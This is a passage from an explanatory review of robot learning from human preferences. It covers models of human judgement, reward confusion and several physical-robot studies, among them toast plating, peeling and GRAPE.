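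Over six simulated tasks, the full system succeeded 89% of the time, against 65% for RL-VLM-F. Part of this gain comes from a rough reward function that the vision-language model writes as code to get the robot started, rather than from better labels. Wu and colleagues therefore varied only the choice of pairs on the drawer task, with a program imitating the vision-language models' answers. Success was 21% with the most informative pairs, 70% with the most answerable ones, and 81% when combining the two criteria.

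The accuracy figures show that vision-language models can recognise progress on a task, such as how far a drawer is open, but not that they can identify what a particular person wants. A model can't determine whether someone minds the gripper touching the toast unless that person says so.

### A wrong account of how people judge

Careful, consistent answers can still mislead the learner if the preference model misdescribes how people judge. The partial-return model, for instance, ignores the situations in which a segment starts and ends. Knox and colleagues question this with an example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, while the other was about to crash and escapes with a scrape.

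Suppose a scrape costs 5 and a crash costs 100. The first car has lost nothing so far and the second has lost 5, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first car 99% of the time. The regret model makes the opposite prediction. When chance plays no part, the regret of a segment is

V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end)),

where V\* is again the best return achievable from a state. The speeding car starts with a value of 0 and ends with a value of −100, so its regret is 100. The escaping car starts at −5, because a scrape is the best it can manage, then loses those 5 points and ends at 0. Its regret is 0.

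Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by asking Mechanical Turk workers to compare short stretches of a simulated delivery route on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, running into a sheep lost 50, and each step lost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface. Coins added a point and roadblocks subtracted one. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better than the partial-return model did. Reward functions learned from those choices under the regret model also tended to produce better policies.

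This is direct evidence about human judgement, but it comes from a small grid where a good route is fairly easy to recognise. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely when they know little about the task. Someone watching a robot arm, for example, may not know whether a different grip would have been better.

The regret model also assumes that people rank good decisions above good luck. If a risky grip happens to work, some people will rank the attempt highly because the toast arrived, and others will mark it down because the arm nearly dropped it. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question, so the instructions to the rankers are part of the method.

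The choice between the two models often doesn't matter for complete demonstrations. They make identical predictions if both demonstrations start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no chance, because the starting values are then equal and no reward remains after the end. The models disagree mainly about segments cut from the middle of a demonstration. Neither model describes how T-REX's segments get their labels, because T-REX derives those from the ranking of whole demonstrations.

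Later evidence on the regret model is indirect. CPL, which relies on that model, had mixed results with human labels. Those tests compared whole algorithms, so they don't show which account of human judgement is more accurate.

### Rankers who want different things

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf normally holds cooked meals and has some space. The middle shelf holds fruit but is full, so adding the banana may knock something off. The bottom shelf has plenty of room but is meant for toys.

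If half the users rank the shelves top, middle, bottom and the other half rank them in reverse, every comparison between two shelves splits 50–50. The best-fitting single reward function therefore gives all three shelves the same score. A robot trained on it might well choose the middle shelf, which no user ranked first.

Pairwise labels can hide disagreement between users if the algorithm doesn't know who gave which label. Suppose half the users rank three shelves top, middle, bottom and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50–50. The comparisons would split the same way if half the users ranked the shelves middle, top, bottom and the other half reversed that order. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because the middle shelf always comes second in one and the top shelf always comes second in the other.

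Myers and colleagues therefore learn several reward functions from full rankings. They assume that each ranking comes from one of M groups, that group m supplies a share α_m of the rankings, and that each group follows its own Plackett-Luce model:

P(ranking) = α₁P₁(ranking) + α₂P₂(ranking) + … + α_M P_M(ranking).

The algorithm estimates each group's share of the rankings and its reward function together. Suppose group 1 supplies 60% of the rankings and scores the top, middle and bottom shelves 2, 1 and 0, while group 2 scores them 0, 1 and 2. The ranking top, middle, bottom has a probability of 0.49 in group 1 and 0.02 in group 2, so its overall probability is 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.30. Someone who gives this ranking has about a 97% chance of belonging to group 1.

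With unlimited rankings of K items each, this method can almost always recover the groups if their number, M, is at most ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!, the factorial of (K − 2)/2 rounded down. Rankings of six items are enough for two groups, and rankings of eight are enough for up to six. If people should not have to rank more than about seven items, the theorem covers only two groups. It gives a sufficient condition, though, so shorter rankings may work in practice.

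Learning a separate reward for each person would be simpler but leaves little data for each one. The same person may also want different things at different times, like a timid driver who is suddenly in a hurry. Myers and colleagues tested their method on a lunar landing game and with users of a physical robot arm, and report that it needed less data than the methods they adapted for comparison. Even with the groups separated, the robot still has to find out which group its user belongs to before it can choose what to do next.

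### The right order for the wrong reason

Suppose four recordings show an arm sliding a spatula under toast, and the arm always presses harder when it moves faster. The person wants the arm to move fast and press gently, but cares more about speed, so they rank the fastest attempt highest. Each row of the table shows a reward function that the algorithm might learn, with speed in centimetres per second and force in newtons.

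| Learned return | 5 cm/s, 2 N | 10 cm/s, 4 N | 15 cm/s, 6 N | 20 cm/s, 8 N | 20 cm/s, 2 N (not seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 2.5 × force | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 × speed − 2.5 × force | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 0.86 × speed + 0.34 × force | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 18 |

Only 2 × speed − 2.5 × force reflects what the person wants, but all four reward functions have the same training loss. They would also do equally well on held-out recordings in which speed and force kept the same ratio. A robot rewarded for force alone would press the spatula into the tray as hard as it could.

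Training favours some of these reward functions over others. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, both weights start at zero, and the algorithm uses plain gradient descent. Any two recordings differ by some multiple of 5 cm/s and 2 N, so every update changes the two weights in the ratio 5 to 2. The learned reward is therefore a multiple of the one in the last row, which rewards the arm for pressing harder even though the person wants it to press more gently.

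One more comparison, with a fast, gentle attempt ranked above a fast, forceful one, would rule out every reward function in the table except the correct one. But someone would first have to record a fast, gentle attempt, and nobody can tell from the original ranking that one is missing.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem *reward confusion* and compares it to a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so the player may learn to run right instead of going for the coin.

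#### Accurate predictions, failed policies

Tien and colleagues show that this can happen even with a lot of data. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. To get attempts of varying quality, they added different amounts of noise to an expert policy, much as D-REX does. A program labelled 52,326 pairs of attempts using the true reward, as many pairs as a full ranking of 324 attempts contains. The table shows averages over three training runs.

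| Task | Held-out preferences predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave higher returns to these unsuccessful policies than to the policies trained on the true reward. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the learned rewards successfully, and the policies failed because those rewards were wrong.

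On Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Higher speed was associated with slightly higher reward in the recordings, so the learned reward favoured speed, and spinning took the arm far beyond any speed in the data. On the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front in the recordings. The reward model learned to give higher reward for a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. The difference is negative when the spoon is behind the person's head, so a spoon there earned more reward than a spoon in the mouth.

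Tien and colleagues looked for causes by changing the reward model's inputs. Removing joint angles and other irrelevant measurements helped a great deal on Reacher. It didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the model had used it in the wrong way.

Hiding relevant information from the reward model was also harmful. In a further feeding test, training with a reward model that could observe the food led to 97% success, compared with 4% when the reward model couldn't observe it. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The policy itself didn't need to observe the food, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing it.

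Itch scratching was the hardest task to fix. A proper scratch requires contact with the right spot, movement since the last contact, and limited force. The reward model had all the necessary measurements but couldn't combine them, even with more data or a larger network. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added a signal for whether a scratch had occurred. On a physical robot, someone would have to build a detector to provide that signal.

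The researchers also tried penalising the policy for straying from the recorded behaviour, but this made performance worse. These failures suggest that the walking and running tests make reward learning look better than it is, because a model that only learns to favour speed is mostly right on those tests.

#### Checking a policy against many rewards

The statistical safeguard in Brown's dissertation addresses this problem by sampling many reward functions that fit the ranking. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) tests it on Atari under the name Bayesian REX. The method trains a network to extract 64 features from the screen, freezes the network, and samples only the weights on those features. A laptop can draw 100,000 reward functions this way in about five minutes.

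Policies trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games tested and T-REX in three. The samples also give a cautious estimate of any policy's return, which is the value that the return exceeds under 95% of the sampled rewards.

On Beam Rider, the researchers tested a policy that did nothing until the game timed out. It scored 0 points, but its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a policy that scored about 2,600. The cautious estimates were −1,557 for doing nothing and 31.5 for the other policy. The predicted return for doing nothing varied widely across the sampled rewards, which exposed the problem.

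The check worked less well on Breakout. A policy that did nothing got a cautious estimate of 1.0, slightly above the 0.5 for a weak policy that played. The best policy scored 401 points but got an estimate of −370, because it hit bricks that no demonstration had reached. A low estimate therefore means that the ranking leaves a policy's quality uncertain, and the policy may still be excellent. When the researchers added one attempt each by the do-nothing policy and the best policy to the ranking, their estimates changed to −13.5 and 289.

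In the spatula example, the sampled rewards would vary for harder presses, so a policy that pressed very hard would get a low estimate. That would be a good reason to record the missing gentle attempt before letting the arm practise.

#### Asking for the reason

A person can also say why one attempt is better. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, which learns from a preference together with a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents attempts. ReCouPLe splits each attempt's representation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. Training requires the first part to explain the preference. In the strict version, the second part must contribute equally to the rewards of both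 attempts.

Suppose speed and force are the only two dimensions, and a person prefers one recording to its neighbour "because it was faster". The two recordings differ by 5 cm/s in speed and 2 N in force. The learner then has to attribute the preference to speed, which pushes the weight on force towards zero.

The main test used a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always the same colour within each task, and the researchers then swapped the colours. Another test used a pick-and-place task that was not in the training data. The table shows how often the reward model predicted the correct preference, using the strict version of ReCouPLe.

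| Test | Preferences only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the larger cube, colours swapped | 60% | 82% |
| Placing the larger cube, colours swapped | 82% | 94% |
| Picking up from camera images, colours swapped | 17% | 71% |
| New pick-and-place task | 55% | 66% |

The 17% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so that model must have relied mainly on colour. Reasons helped even when only a quarter of the pairs had them, with accuracy on the first test at 78%. But when the researchers trained on four cube tasks together, accuracy at pulling the larger cube fell from 91% to 86% with reasons.

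A program supplied both the preferences and the reasons, and in the cube tests the reason was always correct. People may leave out what seems too obvious to mention, or give a reason that didn't decide their choice. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect.

The strict version also assumes that only the stated reason matters in a comparison. With the spatula, it would stop the robot from learning to press harder, but also from learning that the person prefers a gentle touch. For comparisons where several things matter, Hwang and colleagues offer a looser version that only requires the stated reason to matter more than everything else. It did better than the strict version when the researchers gave varied reasons and used background colour as the misleading clue. Neither version can learn about gentleness from four recordings and the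 single reason "because it was faster". The person would have to mention gentleness, or rank the attempts separately for speed and for touch.

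## Does it work on physical robots?

Preferences have helped physical robot arms plate toast, set a table, fold shorts and peel apples more reliably than they did with policies cloned from demonstrations. However, most of the gains were measured in small numbers of trials, and the experiments do not measure how close any robot came to the best possible performance.

Trials on physical robots are scarce because a person has to reset the scene after each one. If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, its long-run success rate could plausibly be between 48% and 85%. Another robot that succeeds in 9 of 20 might be just as good.

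A physical robot also has less information to learn from. A simulator can supply exact positions, but a real robot has to infer from camera images whether a spatula is under the toast. Cameras may not show the small differences in force that determine whether a knife peels an apple or gouges it. Long tasks have many stages, so a single preference may have to cover a minute of both good and bad behaviour. There is no hidden reward function for grading the result, so researchers count successes or ask people to rate what the robot did.

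### Two early tests

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) tested a method called DemPref with 15 people and a Fetch robot. The robot's seven-jointed arm had to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used a keyboard to steer the arm through one demonstration, then answered 15 preference queries.

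DemPref assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to the target and the height above the table. The demonstration makes some weightings more probable than others, and the person then narrows them down by choosing between pairs of trajectories. The algorithm selects each pair so that either choice would rule out as many of the remaining weightings as possible.

The same people also trained the robot by inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations. Palan and colleagues used a simulator to train policies on the rewards from both methods, then ran the resulting movements on the physical arm. Significantly more people thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and significantly more would choose DemPref for a similar task. The rewards from inverse reinforcement learning often put so much weight on avoiding the block that the arm never reached for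 the target. People did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, partly because each query took about 45 seconds to generate.

In *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking* (2020), Burke, Lu and colleagues learned rewards from demonstrations without asking anyone for preferences. A person guided the robot arm by hand through ten searches for a lump of Blu Tack, which stood in for a tumour, inside a container of gel. The algorithm then took pairs of images from the same search and labelled the later one as better.

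Many of these labels are wrong, because someone searching for a lump often loses a good view. Training on the 50,000 pairs can still work because, as with T-REX's segments, later images are better on average. A model that assumed steady progress through each search agreed less well with human ratings of the images.

Burke and colleagues ran 15 trials with the time-based reward and 15 with one from inverse reinforcement learning. They graded the final images with a model fitted to 5,000 human comparisons. The average rating was 0.25 with the time-based reward and 0.12 with the other, which often led the robot to miss the lump. The robot's scans were still noisier than the human ones because it could not spread the gel evenly, so it did not do better than its demonstrators.

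### Separate preferences for speed, hygiene and plating

The two worst of the four toast attempts were hard to rank, because one used the spatula but dropped the toast, while the other plated it with the gripper. *Freeform Preference Learning* (FPL), the method Torne and colleagues tested on this task, lets the person prefer the former for hygiene and the latter for plating.

FPL has five steps:

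1. A person watches two complete recordings side by side and chooses the better one on each criterion. FPL drops the label if the two are equal.
2. A reward model learns to score any recording on any criterion.
3. The reward model scores all the recordings on a chosen set of criteria.
4. A policy learns by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded actions, given the scores of the recording they came from.
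5. The robot performs the task with high scores requested, and the new recordings go back to step 1.

The reward model is a vision-language model that receives camera images and a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?" For a trajectory τ and a criterion l, the total score is

r(τ | l) = g(o₁, l) + g(o₁, o₂, l) + … + g(o₁, …, o_T, l),

where o₁ to o_T are the images and g is the network's output after seeing the images so far. Seeing the history matters because a single image of toast on a plate does not reveal whether the gripper touched it. The training loss is the Bradley-Terry cross-entropy, added up over all the criteria that the person judged. Because the criterion is ordinary text, "fast" and "speed" can share what the model has learned.

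FPL then standardises the scores. If hygiene scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, a recording that scores 7 gets a hygiene value of 2.0. The policy receives these values as text alongside the instruction, for example "speed: 0.5, hygiene: 2.0". The policy starts from π0.5, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which is a network pretrained on robot data to turn images and instructions into movements.

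A policy trained this way can learn from bad recordings without copying them by default, because it learns that dropping the toast goes with a low plating score. Unlike T-REX, FPL never uses trial and error to search for the behaviour that the reward model scores highest. This should reduce the damage from a reward model that overrates strange behaviour. However, someone has to choose which scores to request, and a score far above any in the recordings would require behaviour the policy has never learned.

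#### Four tasks on a Franka arm

Torne and colleagues tested FPL on a Franka arm with two cameras. The arm had to plate toast, set a table with two plates, a cup and cutlery, fold a pair of shorts three times, and put a cube into a particular one of three bowls. For the toast task, annotators wrote their own criteria. They compared 295 pairs of recordings and gave about 1,477 labels under 41 names, most of which concerned plating, hygiene or speed.

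The table gives success rates from 20 trials per method on each task. The method in the second row adds the robot's own successful attempts to the demonstrations before cloning. The methods in the next two rows use FPL's policy training with a single preference for overall quality. One uses the same number of compared pairs as FPL, and the other uses many more so that its number of labels is close to FPL's.

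| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Cloning with successful attempts added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

FPL's average is 38 percentage points higher than the next best method's. Some of this lead comes from the cube task, which tests whether a user can direct the robot to a particular bowl. The other methods apparently had no usable way of receiving that choice, and most of them did about as well as picking a bowl at random. Without the cube task, FPL still averages 73%, compared with 40% for the next best method.

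Overall preferences did surprisingly badly, barely beating cloning on average and doing worse than it on the toast task. More labels hardly helped. With 1,492 overall preferences, the success rate on toast was 10%, compared with 70% for a similar number of labels split by criterion. Torne and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of overall preferences in long tasks. If they are right, much of the difficulty comes from asking annotators for an overall judgement.

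Each label for a separate criterion also took a little over half as long as an overall preference, because someone who has watched two videos can answer several questions about them. As the robot got better at folding shorts, the labels shifted from whether it made each fold to how wrinkled and well aligned the folds were.

The results for individual tasks are quite uncertain. On shorts, FPL scored 55% with a standard error of 11 points, and the best alternative scored 30% with a standard error of 10. The standard errors for the table task are too small for 20 pass-or-fail trials, so its scores probably include partial credit for placing some of the items.

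#### The simulated tests

Torne and colleagues also tested the methods on two simulated tasks, training each method three times. In the first, an arm had to put bread and a can into the correct boxes, in the right order and without dropping them. FPL succeeded 84% of the time (±9 points), compared with 79% (±6) for overall preferences with the same number of labels. The difference is within the reported errors, so this task does not show that separate criteria help.

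Success depended heavily on how the policy was trained. When the researchers used FPL's reward model to weight the recordings for cloning, instead of giving the scores to the policy, the success rate was only 18%.

In the second task, the arm had to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. FPL placed the nut on the right peg every time, in 253 steps on average, faster than any demonstration on that peg. Policies trained on overall preferences took over 390 steps. FPL had combined the speed of the fast left-peg demonstrations with the target of the slow right-peg ones.

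The researchers then had the same policy use the left peg, and it again succeeded every time. They describe FPL as the only method that did well on both pegs, but in their detailed results, overall preferences also led to at least 96% success on the left peg, though more slowly.

### Peeling with a knife

Peeling is a harder test of contact, because the blade can slip off the skin or cut into the flesh. *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained a seven-jointed Kinova arm with a force sensor and two wrist cameras. The arm first learned by imitating 50 to 200 demonstrations, then improved with human feedback.

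That feedback consisted of scores from one expert, who put each half-second piece of a peel into one of six thickness categories and rated the whole peel from 0 to 9. Lin and colleagues combined the two into a reward for every step and trained a network to predict it. On recordings left out of training, the network put more than 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert's scores.

The cloned policy then stayed fixed while a second network learned to correct it. If the cloned policy would move the blade 2 millimetres and a recorded action moved it 3, the target correction is 1 millimetre. As in PAIL, examples with higher rewards get exponentially more weight. The method also penalises large corrections, which helps keep the blade in contact with the skin.

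A peel counted as a success if it scored above 3 on the 0-to-9 scale. On apples, the corrections raised the number of successes from three in five trials to five in five, and the average score from 3.8 to 7.1. On potatoes, successes rose from four in five to five in five, and the average score from 5.9 to 7.3. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a long-run success rate as low as 57%, so the success counts are weak evidence. The higher scores are stronger evidence, especially for apples.

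The method was also fragile. Lin and colleagues tried ten variations, such as using only one kind of score, keeping only the best steps or retraining the whole policy. None succeeded more often than the uncorrected policy on either food. Giving the robot one reward for each whole trajectory led to 40% success on apples and none on potatoes. Ranking demonstrations also means judging each one as a whole, so it may be too coarse for such delicate work.

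The peeling study gives some idea of how good the human demonstrations were. Ten peels by a person steering the arm averaged 8.5, higher than the trained robot's scores. The person was peeling cucumbers, which may be easier, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Letting a program rank the attempts

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, removed the human ranker. Their method splits a task into stages, and a language model writes a cost function for each stage, for instance with penalties for collisions or long paths. A program then ranks the robot's attempts by

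0.01 × log π(τ) + 0.01 × stage score + 2 × success,

where π(τ) is the probability that the policy gives to the attempt, the stage score falls as the costs rise, and success is 1 or 0.

Zhang and colleagues chose the weights to make the three parts contribute about equally. But if costs are never negative, the stage score is at most 1 and adds at most 0.01 to the total, compared with 2 for success. The first term also rewards the policy for doing what it already tends to do, which seems an odd way to improve it. The stage costs still appeared to help, since leaving them out reduced average success in simulation from 43% to 37%.

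GRAPE trains the policy directly, without a reward model. Its loss resembles that of CPL, but it measures each probability relative to the policy before this training, π₀:

loss = −log logistic(β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − β log(π(A)/π₀(A))),

where B is the better attempt and β sets how strongly the loss reacts. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of B and halved that of A, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8.

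For the physical tests, a Franka arm attempted each of 15 tasks five times, and the program kept the best and worst attempt at each. These 30 recordings were the only preference data. The researchers then gave each method ten trials on each of 30 tasks, many with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or instructions. A trial counted as a success if the robot completed the task, for example by putting the object in the right place or pressing the right button. GRAPE succeeded in 50.3% of trials, compared with 32.3% for the same VLA trained only on demonstrations.

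With 300 trials per method, this difference is unlikely due to chance. The comparison policy had learned only from demonstrations, so part of the difference may have come from the extra recordings rather than from ranking them. A version that applied preferences to individual steps succeeded in 39.3% of trials.

Changing the cost functions changed which aspect of the robot's behaviour improved. When the ranking emphasised safety, collisions fell from 53% to 30% in physical tests. When it emphasised efficiency, the average attempt shortened from 142 steps to 126, but collisions rose to 58%.

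### A reward model for many robots

DemPref, FPL and the peeling method all learn a reward from feedback on the task being learned. A general reward model could instead score a new task from video and a written instruction. Robometer, the model by Liang and colleagues that combines progress labels with comparisons, was trained on over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot.

A program makes Robometer's comparisons in three ways. It ranks a successful attempt above a failed one, a video that matches the instruction above one showing a different task, and a normal video above one that runs partly backwards, which imitates a robot undoing its own work. These labels need no annotators, but they describe only success at the task, not a particular person's taste.

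Liang and colleagues tested the model on scenes from three institutions that were not in its training data. They scored its rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model puts failed, mediocre and successful attempts in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. Training on progress alone gave a score of 0.31. Adding comparisons that excluded failed attempts raised it to 0.54, and including the failures raised it to 0.64. Without ties, these scores would mean the model ordered about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly.

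The strongest earlier model was RoboReward, which predicts progress on a scale from 1 to 5. To create examples of failure, its developers had other AI models write instructions that did not match what the robot had done. Its two versions scored 0.50 and 0.47. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so its advantage did not come only from having more recordings.

Both models then supplied rewards for reinforcement learning on a physical arm, with 20 trials to test each result. The arm started with a pretrained policy that succeeded 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of practice, or 10,000 steps, success was 85% with Robometer's reward and 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the full reward for picking up the wrong object, which taught the robot to do so and ended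 the attempt early.

Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to detect failures in 100 recordings from unfamiliar scenes. Its average F1 score, which is lowered by both missed failures and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. Robometer's scores ranged from 0.94 for moving a banana to 0.58 for folding a towel. A robot learning to fold towels from Robometer's judgements would often get the wrong feedback.

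### Training on success labels alone

A simpler alternative is to record only whether each attempt succeeded and how long it took. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *π\*0.6* to train a two-armed robot to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. Each step subtracts 1 point from the attempt's score, success adds nothing, and failure brings a large penalty. A network learns to predict the rest of the score, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left.

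Suppose the network predicts that 300 steps remain and, 50 steps later, that 200 remain. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so its actions have an estimated advantage of 50. If the advantage is above a threshold set for the task, the policy's training text includes "Advantage: positive". Otherwise, it includes "Advantage: negative". When the robot works on its own, the text always includes "Advantage: positive".

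The policy training is similar to FPL's, except that a single yes-or-no signal replaces several scores. In some tasks, people also took over to correct mistakes, and the training treats every correction as positive. On laundry, Amin and colleagues' approach completed more items per hour than two others that used the same data, one of which gave more weight to better actions. Torne and colleagues likewise found that giving the scores to the policy worked better than using them as weights, although weighting worked for the peeling robot's small corrections.

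Human raters judged each attempt on several aspects of quality, and the researchers combined their answers into a success label. Further practice on the espresso and varied laundry tasks more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version fine-tuned on demonstrations. Success was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, and the preference studies did not attempt this kind of reliability test.

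Success labels can capture a preference if someone can state it as a rule. In one test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, the robot met this standard 97% of the time. But the labels can't be used to rank two shirts that pass in the same time, or two attempts that fail. On the table-setting task, where a perfect result was rare, the robot trained on successful attempts learned to put things in the right places but still dropped the plates.

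Direct comparisons mostly favour richer feedback. In the simulated bread-and-can task, a version of the π\*0.6 approach succeeded 17% of the time, against 79% for overall preferences. On a physical arm learning from a mixture of good and poor recordings, Robometer's reward led to 2.4 times as many successes as the better of RoboReward and a plain success signal. The important exception is FPL's hardware test, where adding successful attempts to the cloning data worked slightly better than overall preferences (37% against 34%), though FPL's separate criteria did better than both.

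FPL and the π\*0.6 approach have not been compared fairly. The detailed hardware results for FPL do not include the π\*0.6 approach, and the simulated version of it had no human corrections and far less data than Amin and colleagues used. Their model was pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Success labels seem most suitable when the robot already succeeds fairly often and mainly needs to become faster and more reliable. Preferences add more when successes are rare or when it matters how the robot succeeds.

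### What carried over from simulation

The labelling method has transferred well to physical robots. T-REX used a Bradley-Terry loss on simulated robots. FPL uses the same loss on camera recordings, and GRAPE applies a closely related one directly to a policy. The gains over cloning have transferred too, most convincingly in the FPL and GRAPE tests.

Policy learning has changed more. T-REX trained its policies from scratch with long practice in simulation. The recent physical robots started with a policy that could already do part of the task, then learned from much less practice. FPL's toast task used 148 demonstrations and 128 attempts by the robot, whereas a million steps would require at least 3,300 attempts. These experiments show that preferences can improve a competent policy, which is easier than learning a whole task from a reward model.

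A policy that does better than cloning may still do worse than the demonstrator, because cloned policies are often worse than the people they copy. The toast and table results do not include success rates for the demonstrations. Amin and colleagues compare their final model with earlier models, not with the people who steered the robot. Only the ultrasound robot was clearly compared with human performance, and it did worse.

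None of these studies measures how far the robot's behaviour is from optimal. That distance cannot be inferred from the theory either, because nobody has verified the theory's assumptions about coverage and human choices on these robots. A success rate of 94% depends on where the researchers set the standard. Peels that score 4 and 9 both count as successes, so a high rate does not show that the behaviour is close to optimal.

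Researchers could at least put bounds on how far a robot is from the best possible policy for something measurable, such as speed. If a skilled operator plates the toast in 12 seconds and the robot takes 20, the robot is at least 8 seconds slower than the best possible policy. If the toast has to travel 60 centimetres and the gripper cannot exceed 1 metre per second, no policy can finish in under 0.6 seconds, so the robot is at most 19.4 seconds slower. That range is wide, and there is no equivalent calculation for hygiene or neatness.
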